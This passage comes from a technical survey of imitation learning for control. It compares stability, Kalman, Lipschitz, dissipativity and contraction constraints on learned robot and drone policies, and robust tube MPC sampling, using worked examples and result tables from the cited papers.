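where each ∗ stands for the transpose of the entry across the diagonal. As γ grows, it reduces to the plain stability condition.

For the one-number system with an uncertain coefficient, v is the coefficient's error times x, and the norm is 1/(1 − |1.2 + k|). An error of up to 0.1 requires γ = 10, which allows k between −2.1 and −0.3. These are exactly the slopes that keep the system stable for every coefficient from 1.1 to 1.3. In larger systems the test is usually stricter than necessary, because bounding only the overall size of the error allows for combinations of errors that cannot occur.

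The same constraint can limit the imitation gap. If v is the action error on the expert's states and z is the gap, the norm bounds the ratio of z to v. Requiring a gain no worse than the expert's gain of 2 restricts k to between −1.7 and −0.7.

### Assuming that the expert is optimal

A stronger assumption about the expert narrows the choice further. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, require the learned policy to be optimal for some quadratic cost. This means that it minimises the long-run average of xᵀSx + uᵀRu for some weights S and R, which the fit may choose. Control engineers call such a policy a linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The constraint takes its name from Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on which linear policies are optimal in this sense. A matrix P has to exist with

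S + AᵀP(A + BK) − P = 0 and RK + BᵀP(A + BK) = 0,

where S and P have no negative eigenvalues and R is positive definite.

These equations are linear in K when (P, S, R) are fixed, and linear in (P, S, R) when K is fixed, but not linear in all of them together. Palan and colleagues therefore use ADMM as a heuristic, run it from six starting points and keep the best fit. If the state weight S is zero, applying no control is optimal, so K = 0 satisfies the constraint even for an unstable system. Requiring S to be positive definite rules this out.

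The table compares the slopes that each requirement allows in the one-number example.

| Requirement | Allowed k |
|---|---|
| Stable with coefficient 1.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 |
| Stable for every coefficient from 1.1 to 1.3 | −2.1 to −0.3 |
| Shrinks by at least 10% per step for every coefficient from 1.1 to 1.3 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Gain of at most 2 from action error to state | −1.7 to −0.7 |
| Optimal for some quadratic cost with a positive state weight | −1.2 to −0.37 |

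An expert whose feedback law has slope −1.5 is stable but overshoots zero at every step, which is not optimal under any quadratic cost of this form. With the Kalman constraint, the fitted slope would therefore stay near −1.2, however many demonstrations were used.

### What the constraints gained in simulation

A constraint matters most when data are scarce and noisy. If the expert is linear and its actions contain no noise, about as many recorded states as state variables are enough to determine K exactly. In Palan and colleagues' first example, which had four states, two inputs and strong noise on the expert's actions, ordinary fitting sometimes returned policies with infinite cost, while fitting under the Kalman constraint never did.

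Havens and Hu compared the methods on random systems of the same size, with three types of expert and ten systems per type. The first type was stable but had little stability margin. With 5 to 50 recorded state-action pairs, ordinary fitting often produced unstable policies. Policies fitted under the stability constraint were stable in every trial and stayed close to the expert's trajectories. The Kalman constraint left a large gap because it pulled the fit towards policies with more margin than the expert had.

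With LQR-optimal experts and only 2 to 20 pairs, the Kalman constraint was difficult to outperform, although ADMM with the stability constraint approached its performance as data increased. The third type of expert minimised the H-infinity norm. Havens and Hu set the limit γ at 0.1 above the lowest achievable norm, and the constrained policies stayed within it in all trials. With few demonstrations, the other methods gave much larger norms. This test favours the constraint because an engineer with a human expert would not know how robust that person's policy is, and might set γ so low that the constraint excludes it.

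### Neural network policies

A neural network's slope changes from state to state, so one matrix no longer describes the closed loop. In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020), Yin, Seiler and colleagues keep the linear dynamics and bound the network's nonlinear parts. Their networks use tanh units, which are almost linear near zero and flatten out further away.

With the policy u = −0.7 tanh(x) on the one-number system, the closed loop multiplies the state by a factor between 0.5 and 0.67 when x is between −1 and 1. This is because tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x on that interval. On a wider interval the lower bound has a smaller slope, and at |x| = 3.49 the factor reaches 1. Beyond that point the state grows, because the action cannot exceed 0.7 in size. The interval from −3.49 to 3.49 is the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system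 converges to its target. The looser bound that tanh(x) lies between 0 and x holds everywhere, but it allows a factor as large as 1.2, so it is too weak to prove stability.

For a whole network, the method works as follows:

1. Specify a safe set of states around the target. Pass its range through the network layer by layer to find the range of each unit's input.
2. On that range, bound each unit's output w between αv and v, where v is its input. For inputs up to v̄ in size, α is tanh(v̄)/v̄.
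3. Look for a matrix P ≻ 0 and weights λᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for all x and w that are not both zero, V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(vᵢ − wᵢ) < 0, with V(x) = xᵀPx.
4. Require the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to fit inside the safe set.

Each product in step 3 is a quadratic constraint that is never negative while the unit's output stays between its two lines, so V must decrease. A trajectory that starts inside the ellipsoid therefore stays there and converges to the target, whereas a barrier function would only keep it inside the safe set.

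When the network is fixed, finding P and λ is a convex problem. During training, the weights are also unknown, so the problem again contains products of unknowns. Yin and colleagues first rescale each unit so that its bounding lines have slopes −1 and 1. A change of variables like the one for linear policies then gives an LMI in new matrices Q and L. The network and the certificate must satisfy f(N)Q = L, where N denotes the network's weights and f the rescaling.

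The training objective is the cloning loss, weighted by η₁, minus η₂ log det Q₁, where Q₁ = P⁻¹. Subtracting the log det term favors a larger certified ellipsoid. ADMM alternates between training the network by gradient descent and solving a convex problem for the certificate, until the network and certificate nearly agree.

### Tests and limits of the neural certificate

In the first experiment, a network with two layers of ten units, trained to imitate an MPC expert, balanced an inverted pendulum. The certified region fitted tightly inside the safe set, which allowed angles up to 2.5 radians. However, the dynamics were a linear approximation that overstates gravity's torque about fourfold at 2.5 radians. The certificate therefore applies to the linear model but not to a real pendulum at such angles.

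A second experiment used a model of a 5.5%-scale commercial aircraft and an LQR expert. The certified region was larger than the expert's with both η₂ = 5 and η₂ = 20, and the higher weight gave a larger region but a less accurate copy of the expert. A vehicle-steering task showed the same trade-off. Raising η₂ from 100 to 500 increased det Q₁ from 543 to 663, which is only about 10% more volume, and the policy followed the expert less closely. Both networks took about 0.01 seconds to simulate 500 steps, compared with 0.38 seconds for the MPC expert.

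ADMM stopped with small mismatches between network and certificate, for example 0.17 for the pendulum, so the certificate applies to a network slightly different from the trained one. An engineer can correct this by freezing the trained weights and solving the convex problem for P and λ again.

Yin and colleagues also restrict the network by setting all its constant terms to zero, which keeps the target an equilibrium. A tanh network without constant terms always satisfies π(−x) = −π(x), so it cannot copy an expert who corrects equal deviations to the left and right by different amounts. They did not include model error, and they say the condition would remain convex for only limited kinds of it.

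Network size is a further limit, because the time needed to solve for the certificate grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. For the pendulum, L has 462 entries. With 100 units per layer it would have 40,602, and solving would take nearly 700,000 times as long.

### Limiting how fast the action can change

If the dynamics are unknown, the engineer can still constrain the policy itself. In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) fit a policy to the demonstrations under the constraint that its action changes by at most α per unit of distance between states. The smallest α for which this holds is the policy's Lipschitz constant.

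This constraint does not guarantee stability by itself. On the one-number system, u = −0.1x satisfies any limit of at least 0.1, but the state still diverges, while a limit below 0.2 excludes every stabilising linear policy. The guarantee also requires the learned action to be within ε of the expert's at every state in a ball around the target. If sensor errors are at most ζ, the executed action differs from the expert's by at most ε + αζ. Al Makdah and colleagues prove that if this sum is below a threshold set by the expert's stability and the size of the ball, the state stays in the ball and its eventual distance from the expert's trajectory is at most proportional to the sum.

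The slope limit also makes it possible to bound ε from data. If every state is within δ of a demonstrated one and the expert's own Lipschitz constant is α*, then

ε ≤ (α + α*)δ + (largest training error).

With α = α* = 0.7 and no training error, ε = 0.05 requires δ = 0.036. For one state variable between −1 and 1, 28 evenly spaced states are enough. A grid with the same spacing in four variables has about 615,000 states.

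A smaller α makes the policy less sensitive to sensor errors but may prevent it from copying the expert. Al Makdah and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle with an LQR expert whose Lipschitz constant was 0.51. With α = 1, the policy copied the expert exactly, and its performance deteriorated as the expert's did when they added sensor errors of up to 0.5. With α = 0.1, it followed the path poorly, but the sensor errors made almost no difference.

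Training needs no model. The algorithm chooses actions at sampled states and limits how much they differ between connected states, and this discretised problem is convex. The theorem's threshold is harder to check because it depends on how strongly actions affect the system and on constants of the expert's cost. The theorem also assumes that the expert is optimal for a smooth, strongly convex cost.

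### Using physical properties instead of an accurate model

Some facts about a machine remain true even when its parameters are unknown. A chain of masses connected by springs and dampers cannot release more energy than it has received, whatever the masses and stiffnesses. With forces as inputs u and velocities as outputs y, the product yᵀu is the power flowing in, and

∫₀ᵀ yᵀu dt ≥ β

for every T and every input, where β depends only on the initial conditions. A system with this property is passive. If the machine and its controller are both passive, and at least one of them strictly so, their feedback loop is stable.

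Strong, LoCicero and Bridgeman (2022), in *Dissipative Imitation Learning for Robust Dynamic Output Feedback*, turned this into a constraint for imitation. They use the broader property of dissipativity, which replaces yᵀu with

yᵀXy + 2yᵀYu + uᵀZu.

Setting X = 0, Y = ½I and Z = 0 gives passivity, while X = −I, Y = 0 and Z = γ²I gives a gain of at most γ. An engineer can combine the properties of separate parts, such as one known to be passive and another with a known gain, into a property of the whole machine, and that property determines which controllers are safe.

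The controller consists of an observer, which estimates the machine's state from its measured outputs, and a feedback matrix C, which turns the estimate into an action. Strong and colleagues design the observer first and learn only C. The constraint then applies only to the controller and is an LMI in C and a Lyapunov matrix. The loss is also convex in C, so a solver can find the best fit, which neither algorithm for the closed-loop LMI guarantees. A solution always exists for the types of constraint they use, provided the observer is stable.

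Requiring the controller to be passive can worsen its fit to the expert's feedback. If the observer is dx̂/dt = −x̂ + y and the controller's output is cx̂, passivity only requires c ≥ 0. With several variables, it requires C = BᵀP, where B is now the observer's input matrix and P is a Lyapunov matrix for the observer. An expert's feedback may not have this form.

### What happens when the model is wrong

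Strong and colleagues tested the idea on chains of four masses whose true parameters differed from the designer's model. With one training trajectory and 50% parameter error, the unconstrained policy was stable on only 70% of the systems. Policies constrained to be passive were stable on all of them, as were policies fitted with Havens and Hu's stability constraint.

The ranking changed in a second test with 25 trajectories and a wider range of parameters. At 25% parameter error, policies fitted with Havens and Hu's constraint were stable on only 77.5% of the systems, and the share fell further as the error grew. The passive and unconstrained policies were always stable, so constraining the policy with an inaccurate model was worse than using no constraint. The constraint in this test required only closed-loop stability on the nominal model, so the results don't show how the H-infinity version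 would have done with a well-chosen γ.

A year later, in *Dissipative Imitation Learning for Discrete Dynamic Output Feedback Control with Sparse Data*, Strong, LoCicero and Bridgeman (2023) learned the whole controller, including the observer, in discrete time. This makes the loss non-convex. They compared projected gradient descent with iterative convex overbounding, which repeatedly replaces the loss with a convex upper bound that is exact at the current controller. The table shows results on ten random chains of three masses, with 200 training segments of two time steps each.

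| Method | Stable in tests | Reduction in training loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overbounding, constrained | 100% | 82% | 2,760 s |
| Overbounding, unconstrained | 0% | 99.8% | 6,340 s |
| Projected gradient, constrained | 100% | 38% | 16 s |
| Gradient descent, unconstrained | 1% | 88% | 3 s |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 20% | 45% | 0.8 s |

The method that reduced the training loss most never produced a stable controller. The short segments gave the learner little information about the expert's behavior over time, so the unconstrained methods might do better with longer ones. On a nonlinear system with one state variable and an MPC expert, the constrained controllers were again always stable. The neural networks were all stable too, although they had no stability guarantee.

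Dissipativity methods do not require an accurate model, but the machine must have a suitable dissipativity property, such as passivity. The one-number system is not passive, because its state grows without any input. Strong and colleagues derive stability without assuming that the controller copies the expert well. If the machine is linear, the stable loop still limits how far copying errors can drive it from the expert's trajectory. If it is nonlinear, bounded responses do not guarantee that nearby trajectories converge, so a stable controller may still steer the machine away from the demonstrated path.

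## Can the learned motion be built to converge on the demonstrated path?

The stability constraints in the previous section needed either a model of the machine or a physical property such as passivity. Some robot programmers avoid both by splitting the policy in two. The demonstrations train a velocity field, a rule f that gives the desired velocity at each position x, and a separate tracking controller turns that velocity into motor commands. If the tracking is perfect, the robot moves according to

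dx/dt = f(x).

This equation does not include the robot's masses or motors. Because f determines the whole motion, the engineer only has to make the learned field stable, which doesn't require knowing the robot's full dynamics.

*Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models* (Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, 2011) describes this as two loops. The inner loop contains the robot and its tracking controller, which the paper assumes to be input-to-state stable. The outer loop is the learned field. Because the field depends on position, not time, the robot can react when somebody moves it or its target. In one experiment, an industrial arm learned from six demonstrations to put blocks into a container. When the target moved 1.5 seconds into the motion, the generated path immediately turned towards the new position.

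### The Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard's method, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS), fits a mixture of K Gaussian distributions to the recorded pairs of position and velocity. The average velocity that the mixture predicts at x is

f(x) = Σ hₖ(x)(Aₖx + bₖ).

This is a blend of K linear motions. The weights hₖ(x) are positive, sum to one, and depend on how near x is to each Gaussian. For a goal x*, the fit has to satisfy two conditions for every k:

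bₖ = −Aₖx* and Aₖ + Aₖᵀ ≺ 0.

The first makes every linear motion stop at the goal, and the second makes each of them reduce the distance to it. With the Lyapunov function V(x) = ½|x − x*|²,

dV/dt = Σ hₖ(x)(x − x*)ᵀAₖ(x − x*) < 0

everywhere except at the goal, so the robot reaches the goal from any starting point. As with Stable-BC, checking eigenvalues would not be enough. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard give two matrices that both have eigenvalues −1 ± 3.16i, and an equal blend of the two has an eigenvalue of 3.5.

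The constrained fitting problem always has a solution but is not convex, so Khansari-Zadeh and Billard ran the initialisation three or four times and kept the best result.

### Motions that first move away from the goal

SEDS uses the distance to the goal as its Lyapunov function, so the distance must fall throughout the motion. This rules out motions such as backing a gripper out of a box to reach a target behind the box, because the gripper must first move away from the target. If the gripper is at (1, 0) relative to the goal and the demonstrated velocity is (0.2, 1), the distance is increasing, so SEDS cannot reproduce that velocity. The closest velocity that does not increase the distance is (0, 1), so the error is at least 0.2 however many Gaussians or demonstrations the engineer uses.

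Khansari-Zadeh and Billard acknowledge that their conditions may be too strict for some complex motions. *Generating Stable and Collision-Free Policies through Lyapunov Function Learning* (2022) shows such a case, in which a quadratic Lyapunov function failed in one quadrant of a cross-shaped environment because the route there led away from the target.

One remedy is to learn the Lyapunov function from the demonstrations too, as *Learning a Stable Dynamic System with a Lyapunov Energy Function for Demonstratives* (2023) does with a neural network. The function can still be too restrictive. One family built from asymmetric quadratic functions rules out moving straight away from the goal, according to *From Obstacle Avoidance To Motion Learning Using Local Rotation of Dynamical Systems* (2022). *An Energy-based Approach to Ensure the Stability of Learned Dynamical Systems* (Saveriano, 2020)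 fits the field with any regression method and stabilises it at run time, which introduces small deviations from the demonstrated motion.

### Reaching the goal without following the path

Even a perfect fit to the demonstrations does not make SEDS return to their path after a disturbance. Put the goal at the origin and blend two linear motions:

A₁ = [−1, −3; 3, −1] and A₂ = [−1, 3; −3, −1].

Both satisfy the SEDS conditions. The first circles the goal anticlockwise as it moves inwards, and the second circles it clockwise. The first Gaussian is centred 0.5 above the goal and the second 0.5 below, each with variance 0.05 in every direction. Two runs start at distance 1 to the right of the goal, one 0.01 above the horizontal axis and the other 0.01 below. The gap between them grows from 0.02 to about 1.2 in half a time unit, as one passes over the goal and the other under it. Both approach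 the goal at the same rate throughout. If the demonstrator had gone over the goal to avoid an obstacle, a push of 0.02 could send the robot into it.

This happens because the derivative of the blend depends partly on how the weights change from place to place, which SEDS does not limit. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard saw a milder version with the block-moving arm. When the arm started to the left of the container, it went round the container and approached from the right, as in the demonstrations. Adding demonstrations from the left corrected this.

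### Contracting vector fields

To make the robot return to the path, an engineer can require the field to be contracting, so that all its trajectories converge towards one another. Sindhwani, Tu and Khansari (2018), in *Learning Contracting Vector Fields For Stable Imitation Learning*, impose this condition on the Jacobian J of the field:

½(J(x) + J(x)ᵀ) ≼ −τI.

Where this condition holds with τ > 0, the distance between neighbouring trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt). The condition applies to the whole field, including the changing weights, whereas SEDS places a similar condition on each linear piece.

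Sindhwani and colleagues write f as a weighted sum of fixed random functions that all vanish at the goal. The Jacobian is then linear in the weights, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality and the fit is convex. However, they enforce the condition only at sampled points on the demonstrations, so it is not guaranteed to hold at the states in between. Their comparisons used 250 points and τ = 0, which prevents distances from growing at those points but does not force them to shrink. A follow-up described in *Fusion Dynamical Systems with Machine Learning in Imitation Learning* (2024) gives a continuous-time guarantee for motions that start inside a tube around the demonstration.

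Imposing the condition everywhere would bring back the limitation of SEDS. Staying at the goal is itself a trajectory, so every other trajectory would have to get steadily closer to the goal. Enforcing the condition only near a curved path avoids this.

Contraction also restricts speed. Two robots on the same path, one slightly ahead of the other, must converge, so the speed must fall along the path at a rate of at least τ. With τ = 0, the speed may stay constant but cannot rise. A person who starts a pen stroke from rest speeds up first, and a field that meets the contraction condition along the whole path cannot reproduce this acceleration.

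The experiments used four shapes from the LASA handwriting library, which has seven pen strokes for each shape, all ending at the same point. Sindhwani and colleagues started paths through each learned field from 16 positions around the strokes. The table gives the mean distance between a path and the closest demonstration, after aligning the two to ignore differences in timing. The Gaussian version allows general smooth fields, while the curl-free version allows only fields that point downhill on some potential.

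| Shape | SEDS | Contracting, Gaussian | Contracting, curl-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 13,866 | 9,452 | 12,838 |
| C | 14,652 | 10,945 | 15,251 |
| G | 11,493 | 10,638 | 17,768 |
| J | 12,866 | 10,009 | 19,610 |

The Gaussian version stayed 7% to 32% closer to the demonstrations than SEDS, but the curl-free version did worse than SEDS on three of the four shapes. Both versions used the same contraction constraint, so the choice of function family mattered at least as much as the constraint. SEDS and the Gaussian version reached the goal from all 64 starting points. The curl-free version missed it twice according to the result tables, although the text mentions only one miss.

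### Policies that contract for any parameters

A designer can avoid checking individual points by choosing a formula that contracts for all parameter values. For one variable and τ > 0, dx/dt = −(τ + b²)x contracts at a rate of at least τ for every b. With several variables, the matrix −(τI + BᵀB) is negative definite for every matrix B. Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems, a 2024 method by Mohammadi and colleagues, learns a Jacobian that is always negative definite in a compressed space and integrates it to obtain the vector field.

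Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, use a different construction, which they call SCDS:

1. Compute a hidden state z(0) from the robot's starting position.
2. Let z evolve under a recurrent equilibrium network. Its formula guarantees, for any parameters, that two runs a and b satisfy |z_a(t) − z_b(t)| ≤ αe^(−γt)|z_a(0) − z_b(0)|.
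3. Convert z(t) into a planned position with a linear projection and a series of invertible layers. This can change α but not the rate γ.

The trajectory guarantee in step 2 holds if the Jacobian J satisfies JᵀM + MJ ≼ −2γM for a fixed positive definite matrix M. The invertible layers let the planned position move away from the goal while the hidden state approaches its own resting point, so this method can represent the motions that SEDS excludes.

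Every parameter value is allowed, so training uses ordinary gradient descent. Training generates a whole path from each demonstrated starting point and compares it with the demonstration, so it needs recorded positions but not velocities.

To test recovery, Abyaneh and colleagues moved each starting state by up to 10% of its distance from the origin. The table gives the mean squared error from these new starts on the LASA strokes and on robomimic's simulated manipulation tasks. SNDS and SDS-EF are neural methods that guarantee convergence only to the goal.

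| Method | LASA, 2 variables | LASA, 4 variables | robomimic, 6 variables | robomimic, 14 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 8.63 | 19.25 | 11.05 | 44.98 |
| SNDS | 2.73 | 3.65 | 1.58 | 6.88 |
| SDS-EF | 1.78 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 11.10 |
| SCDS | 0.32 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 2.68 |

All four methods had errors between 0.02 and 0.04 when they began the two-variable strokes from the original starting points, so the large differences appeared only away from the data. These results are good evidence that convergence to the goal alone does not ensure a faithful path. They are weaker evidence that contraction explains the whole improvement, because the other methods not only lacked contraction but also trained on velocities instead of whole paths. The two robot trials, with an arm and a wheeled vehicle, were also simulations.

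If the new start is at distance d from a demonstrated one, contraction limits the robot's distance from the demonstration at time t to the policy's copying error plus αe^(−γt)d. Abyaneh and colleagues use this limit to derive a bound on the mean squared error. For the two-variable strokes, the bound was 0.49 and the measured error was 0.32. Their formula adds the squares of the limit's two terms but omits the cross term from squaring their sum, so a safe bound could be up to twice as large. They also estimated α by sampling.

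The policy's equations use the measured position only to set z(0). A push during the motion therefore changes the plan only if the engineer restarts the plan from the new position. The tests varied only the starting state.

### When the robot does not follow the field exactly

*A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia et al., 2025) points out that these guarantees assume a "perfect executor", a controller that tracks the planned motion without error. In practice the robot moves at the planned velocity f(x) plus an error σ, which includes the effects of delays, disturbances and motor limits.

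A contracting field limits how far the velocity error σ can move the robot from the planned path. If σ never exceeds s in size and the field satisfies Sindhwani and colleagues' condition with rate τ throughout the region, the robot stays within s/τ of the path. For example, with τ = 2 per second, an error of 2 centimetres per second moves the robot at most 1 centimetre away. With τ = 0, the same error can add 2 centimetres to the robot's distance from the path every second. A field that only converges to its goal gives no general limit on this distance.

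Delay can do more damage because σ then depends on how the robot is moving. Suppose the field is f(x) = A₁x from the earlier example, which contracts at rate 1, and the tracking controller changes the actual velocity v according to

dv/dt = k(f(x) − v).

This controller is input-to-state stable, as Khansari-Zadeh and Billard require, but the robot converges only if k is greater than 9. With a slower controller, the robot spirals outwards, even though the field and the inner loop are each stable on their own. The engineer therefore has to check both the speed and the stability of the inner loop.

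In Pathak and colleagues' simulated LASA tests, motion with added corrective controllers strayed 12% to 24% as far from the planned path as motion with the learned field alone. Real robots also have limits that a learned field may not account for. *Let the Dynamics Flow* (2026) generates velocities with a model that can enforce stability as a hard constraint, but most failures in its real-robot experiments came from violations of physical constraints, such as imminent self-collisions.

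### Crossings and loops

A velocity field gives one velocity at each position, so its trajectories cannot cross. A figure of eight needs two different velocities at its crossing, and a robot that learns it as a velocity field tends to skip the loop. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard solve this by including velocity in the state and learning accelerations. With this method, a humanoid robot learned a looping hand motion from five demonstrations, using seven Gaussians. For motion in three dimensions, the larger state raises the number of parameters per Gaussian from 25 to 85.

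The stability condition also suits this version less well. When the robot is momentarily at rest away from the goal, neither its distance from the goal nor its speed makes V decrease, but the condition requires V to decrease strictly. The fitted model can meet the condition only if its predicted change in position differs slightly from its velocity variable.

Periodic motions such as stirring or wiping never settle at one point, so SEDS cannot represent them. A strictly contracting field cannot either, because it would make two robots at different points on the same circle converge to each other. *Stabilizing Dynamic Systems through Neural Network Learning* (2024) therefore uses a different kind of Lyapunov function for periodic motions, and *Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025) aims for orbital stability, or convergence to a closed loop.

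Robots at different points along a path can converge to it without converging to each other. *From Movement Primitives to Distance Fields to Dynamical Systems* (2025) adds two terms to form the velocity field. One pulls the robot towards the nearest part of the demonstrated trajectory, and the other copies the demonstrated velocity there. The two terms are perpendicular, so moving along the path does not take the robot farther from it, and the robot can speed up where the demonstrator did.

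### Several valid ways to do a task

Contraction is a poor fit for demonstrations that differ on purpose. If one person passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a contracting field has to bring both trajectories together. Abyaneh and colleagues report that their policy, trained on several robomimic demonstrations, contracts to an average behavior. That is useful when the differences are noise, but the average of a left and a right path may hit the obstacle. *KoopMotion* (2025) has a similar problem because one of its loss terms collapses the learned trajectories onto a single path, which loses variation in the demonstrations.

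SEDS can handle more varied demonstrations, as long as they share a goal. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard trained one model on an arc, a wave and a straight line that approached a target from different sides, and it reproduced all three. The distance-field method can also combine demonstrations, by following whichever is nearest. With either method, a small push when the robot is between two routes can change which one it takes.

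A field that contracts everywhere cannot have two separate goals, such as the two handles of a container, because all its trajectories must converge, including those that start at rest at different goals. *Multi-CONDOR* (2026) trains fields with several resting points or a whole contour of them, but its training encourages this stability without enforcing it. *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) also supports several behaviors but leaves closed-loop stability to future work.

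Diffusion policies can sample different actions in the same state. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) adds a contraction penalty that makes small errors shrink during sampling, but the penalty does not make the robot's trajectories converge.

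## Can a robust controller supply training data around the demonstrations?

The methods so far change how a policy learns or what form it can take. An engineer can instead add training data. In DAgger, the expert labels the states that a half-trained policy reaches. A robust controller makes similar data easier to produce, because its design already includes a region that the system will stay inside and a formula for the action at every state in that region.

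### Model predictive control and tubes

Several of the experts in earlier sections used model predictive control (MPC), which makes a new plan at every time step and carries out only its first action. To make a plan, the controller uses a model to predict the next N states for any candidate list of actions. It picks the lowest-cost list that keeps states and actions within their limits. The cost usually combines the distance from a desired path with the size of the actions.

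Ordinary MPC plans as if the model were exact, so the best path may run right beside a wall, where a gust could cause a collision. Robust tube MPC instead assumes that the real system follows

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where w can be any disturbance within a known bound. A planner computes nominal states x̄ and actions ū for the system without w. A correcting controller with a fixed feedback gain K then plays

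u = ū + K(x − x̄).

Subtracting the plan from the real system leaves an equation for the error e = x − x̄:

e(t+1) = (A + BK)e(t) + w(t).

The error does not depend on the plan, so the same bound on the error holds along every path. The cross-section of the tube is a set Z such that if the error e is in Z, the next error is also in Z for every allowed w.

In the one-number example, K = −0.7 halves the error at each step. If the disturbance is at most 0.1, an error of size z becomes at most 0.5z + 0.1. This bound equals z when z = 0.2, so the tube has a half-width of 0.2. With a weaker gain of K = −0.3, the error shrinks by only 10% per step and the half-width is 1.

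The planner has to leave room for the tube. If the state must stay between −1 and 1, the plan with K = −0.7 must stay between −0.8 and 0.8. The correction can change the action by up to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so if actions must also stay between −1 and 1, the planned actions must stay between −0.86 and 0.86. With K = −0.3, the tube would fill the whole allowed range of states.

### Sampling states from the tube

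Engineers often train a neural network to copy an MPC controller, because the network runs faster. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, use the tube to reduce the number of demonstrations this takes:

1. Choose a bound on the disturbances expected in real use, and design a robust tube MPC for it.
2. Run the controller on the task without disturbances, in simulation or in a lab. Record the states and actions, along with the plan x̄ and ū at each step.
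3. At each step, pick extra states x′ from the tube around x̄ and label them with u′ = ū + K(x′ − x̄).
4. Train the network on the recorded and extra pairs together, using squared error.

Each label in step 3 takes one matrix multiplication instead of an optimisation, and the robot never has to visit the extra states.

Suppose the plan in the one-number example stays at zero. A clean demonstration then contains only the state 0 and the action 0, which fit any slope. Sampling the edges of the tube adds an action of −0.14 at state 0.2 and an action of 0.14 at state −0.2. The wrong-slope policy, u = −0.1x, outputs −0.02 at state 0.2, an error of 0.12. This is 20 times its largest error on the clean demonstration that started at 0.01.

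With more state variables, Tagliabue and How enclose the tube in a box and compare two sampling schemes. Dense sampling takes every corner of the box, and sparse sampling takes the centre of every face. Their drone model has eight state variables, for position, velocity and tilt, so dense sampling adds 256 state-action pairs per step and sparse sampling adds 16.

### Following a path in wind

In the first simulated task, a drone flew a seven-second figure of eight. Tagliabue and How designed the tube for forces of up to 35% of the drone's weight and tested the policies with forces of about 25% to 30%. None of the tube-sampling demonstrations included wind.

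They also tested domain randomisation, which applies random forces to the simulated drone while collecting demonstrations. This resembles noise injection, but the noise acts on the drone instead of the expert's actions. They did not run DART, the noise-injection method from the TaSIL experiments. Another comparison method sampled only a region around each recorded state covering 5% of the tube's cross-section. A run in the table counts as a success if the drone never violates a limit on its state.

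| Method | Success in wind after training levelled off | Demonstrations before average success first reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0% | Not reached |
| DAgger | 97.6% | Not reached |
| Cloning with random forces | 98.7% | 15 |
| DAgger with random forces | 99.1% | 20 |
| Cloning with samples near the path | 53.5% | Not reached |
| Cloning with sparse tube samples | 99.9% | 1 |
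| Cloning with dense tube samples | 100% | 1 |

Sampling near the path used the same label formula and as many samples as the sparse scheme, so its poor result suggests that the size of the sampled region matters. In a second test, the drone's air resistance differed from the value used in training. Nearly every method eventually succeeded in all runs, but tube sampling needed one demonstration, while plain DAgger needed 9 and plain cloning needed 18.

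Sparse tube sampling reduced the number of demonstrations more than it reduced the time. DAgger with random forces took about 10 demonstrations and 10.8 seconds to follow the path reliably, while DAgger with sparse tube samples took one demonstration and 3.8 seconds. Dense sampling took 114 seconds because it added so many extra pairs. The simulator ran as fast as the computer allowed, so these times favour methods that need many demonstrations. On a real drone, each extra demonstration would take at least seven seconds of flight.

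A network trained on one simulated demonstration flew a real drone along a figure of eight at up to 3.4 metres per second in wind from three leaf blowers. In another comparison, the drone flew circles in wind with a 250-gram load hanging from it. The network trained on one demonstration deviated from the robust controller's own path by an average of 3.6 centimetres horizontally and 4.0 centimetres vertically. DAgger with random forces, trained on 20 demonstrations, averaged 4.3 and 3.3 centimetres. The two methods performed similarly, and three circles per method are too few to tell which is better.

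In flights around the circle without disturbances, the robust controller kept a safety margin from the position limits, so its average horizontal distance from the desired path was 27 centimetres, compared with 15 for ordinary MPC. Ordinary MPC broke those limits when the drone carried the load in wind, while the robust controller and both networks did not. On the onboard computer, the network took 0.03 milliseconds to choose an action and the robust controller took 8.4.

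### Learning a flip

A linear model is adequate near hover but not for a 360-degree flip, so Tagliabue and How use a nonlinear version of tube MPC for the flip. The planner computes the nominal path once, and a second MPC corrects deviations from it. The second MPC takes about 7.3 milliseconds to find an action on the training computer, so labelling 100 extra states at each of 150 steps would take about 109 seconds per demonstration.

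They reduce this by computing how the second MPC's first action changes with the current state. This derivative matrix, Kₜ, replaces K in the labelling formula. It takes about 2.3 milliseconds to compute and is used for all the samples at that step, so 150 steps take about a third of a second. The labels are now approximate, with an error that grows with the square of the distance from the recorded state, and the formula assumes that the same limits stay active. The method can compensate by discarding the earlier data and training further on new demonstrations, without extra samples.

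The table shows results from simulations with forces of up to 30% of the drone's weight. The cost gap is the difference between the network's cost and the expert's, as a percentage of the expert's.

| Method | Demonstrations | Success in wind | Cost gap, no wind | Cost gap, wind | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger with random forces | 100 | 97% | 634% | 1,277% | 810 s |
| DAgger with random forces | 200 | 99% | 91% | 274% | 1,970 s |
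| DAgger with 100 samples near the path | 1 | 87% | 12% | 562% | 409 s |
| DAgger with 25 tube samples | 1 | 100% | 579% | 160% | 92 s |
| DAgger with 25 tube samples | 2 | 100% | 366% | 122% | 96 s |
| DAgger with 25 tube samples | 10 | 100% | 110% | 100% | 124 s |

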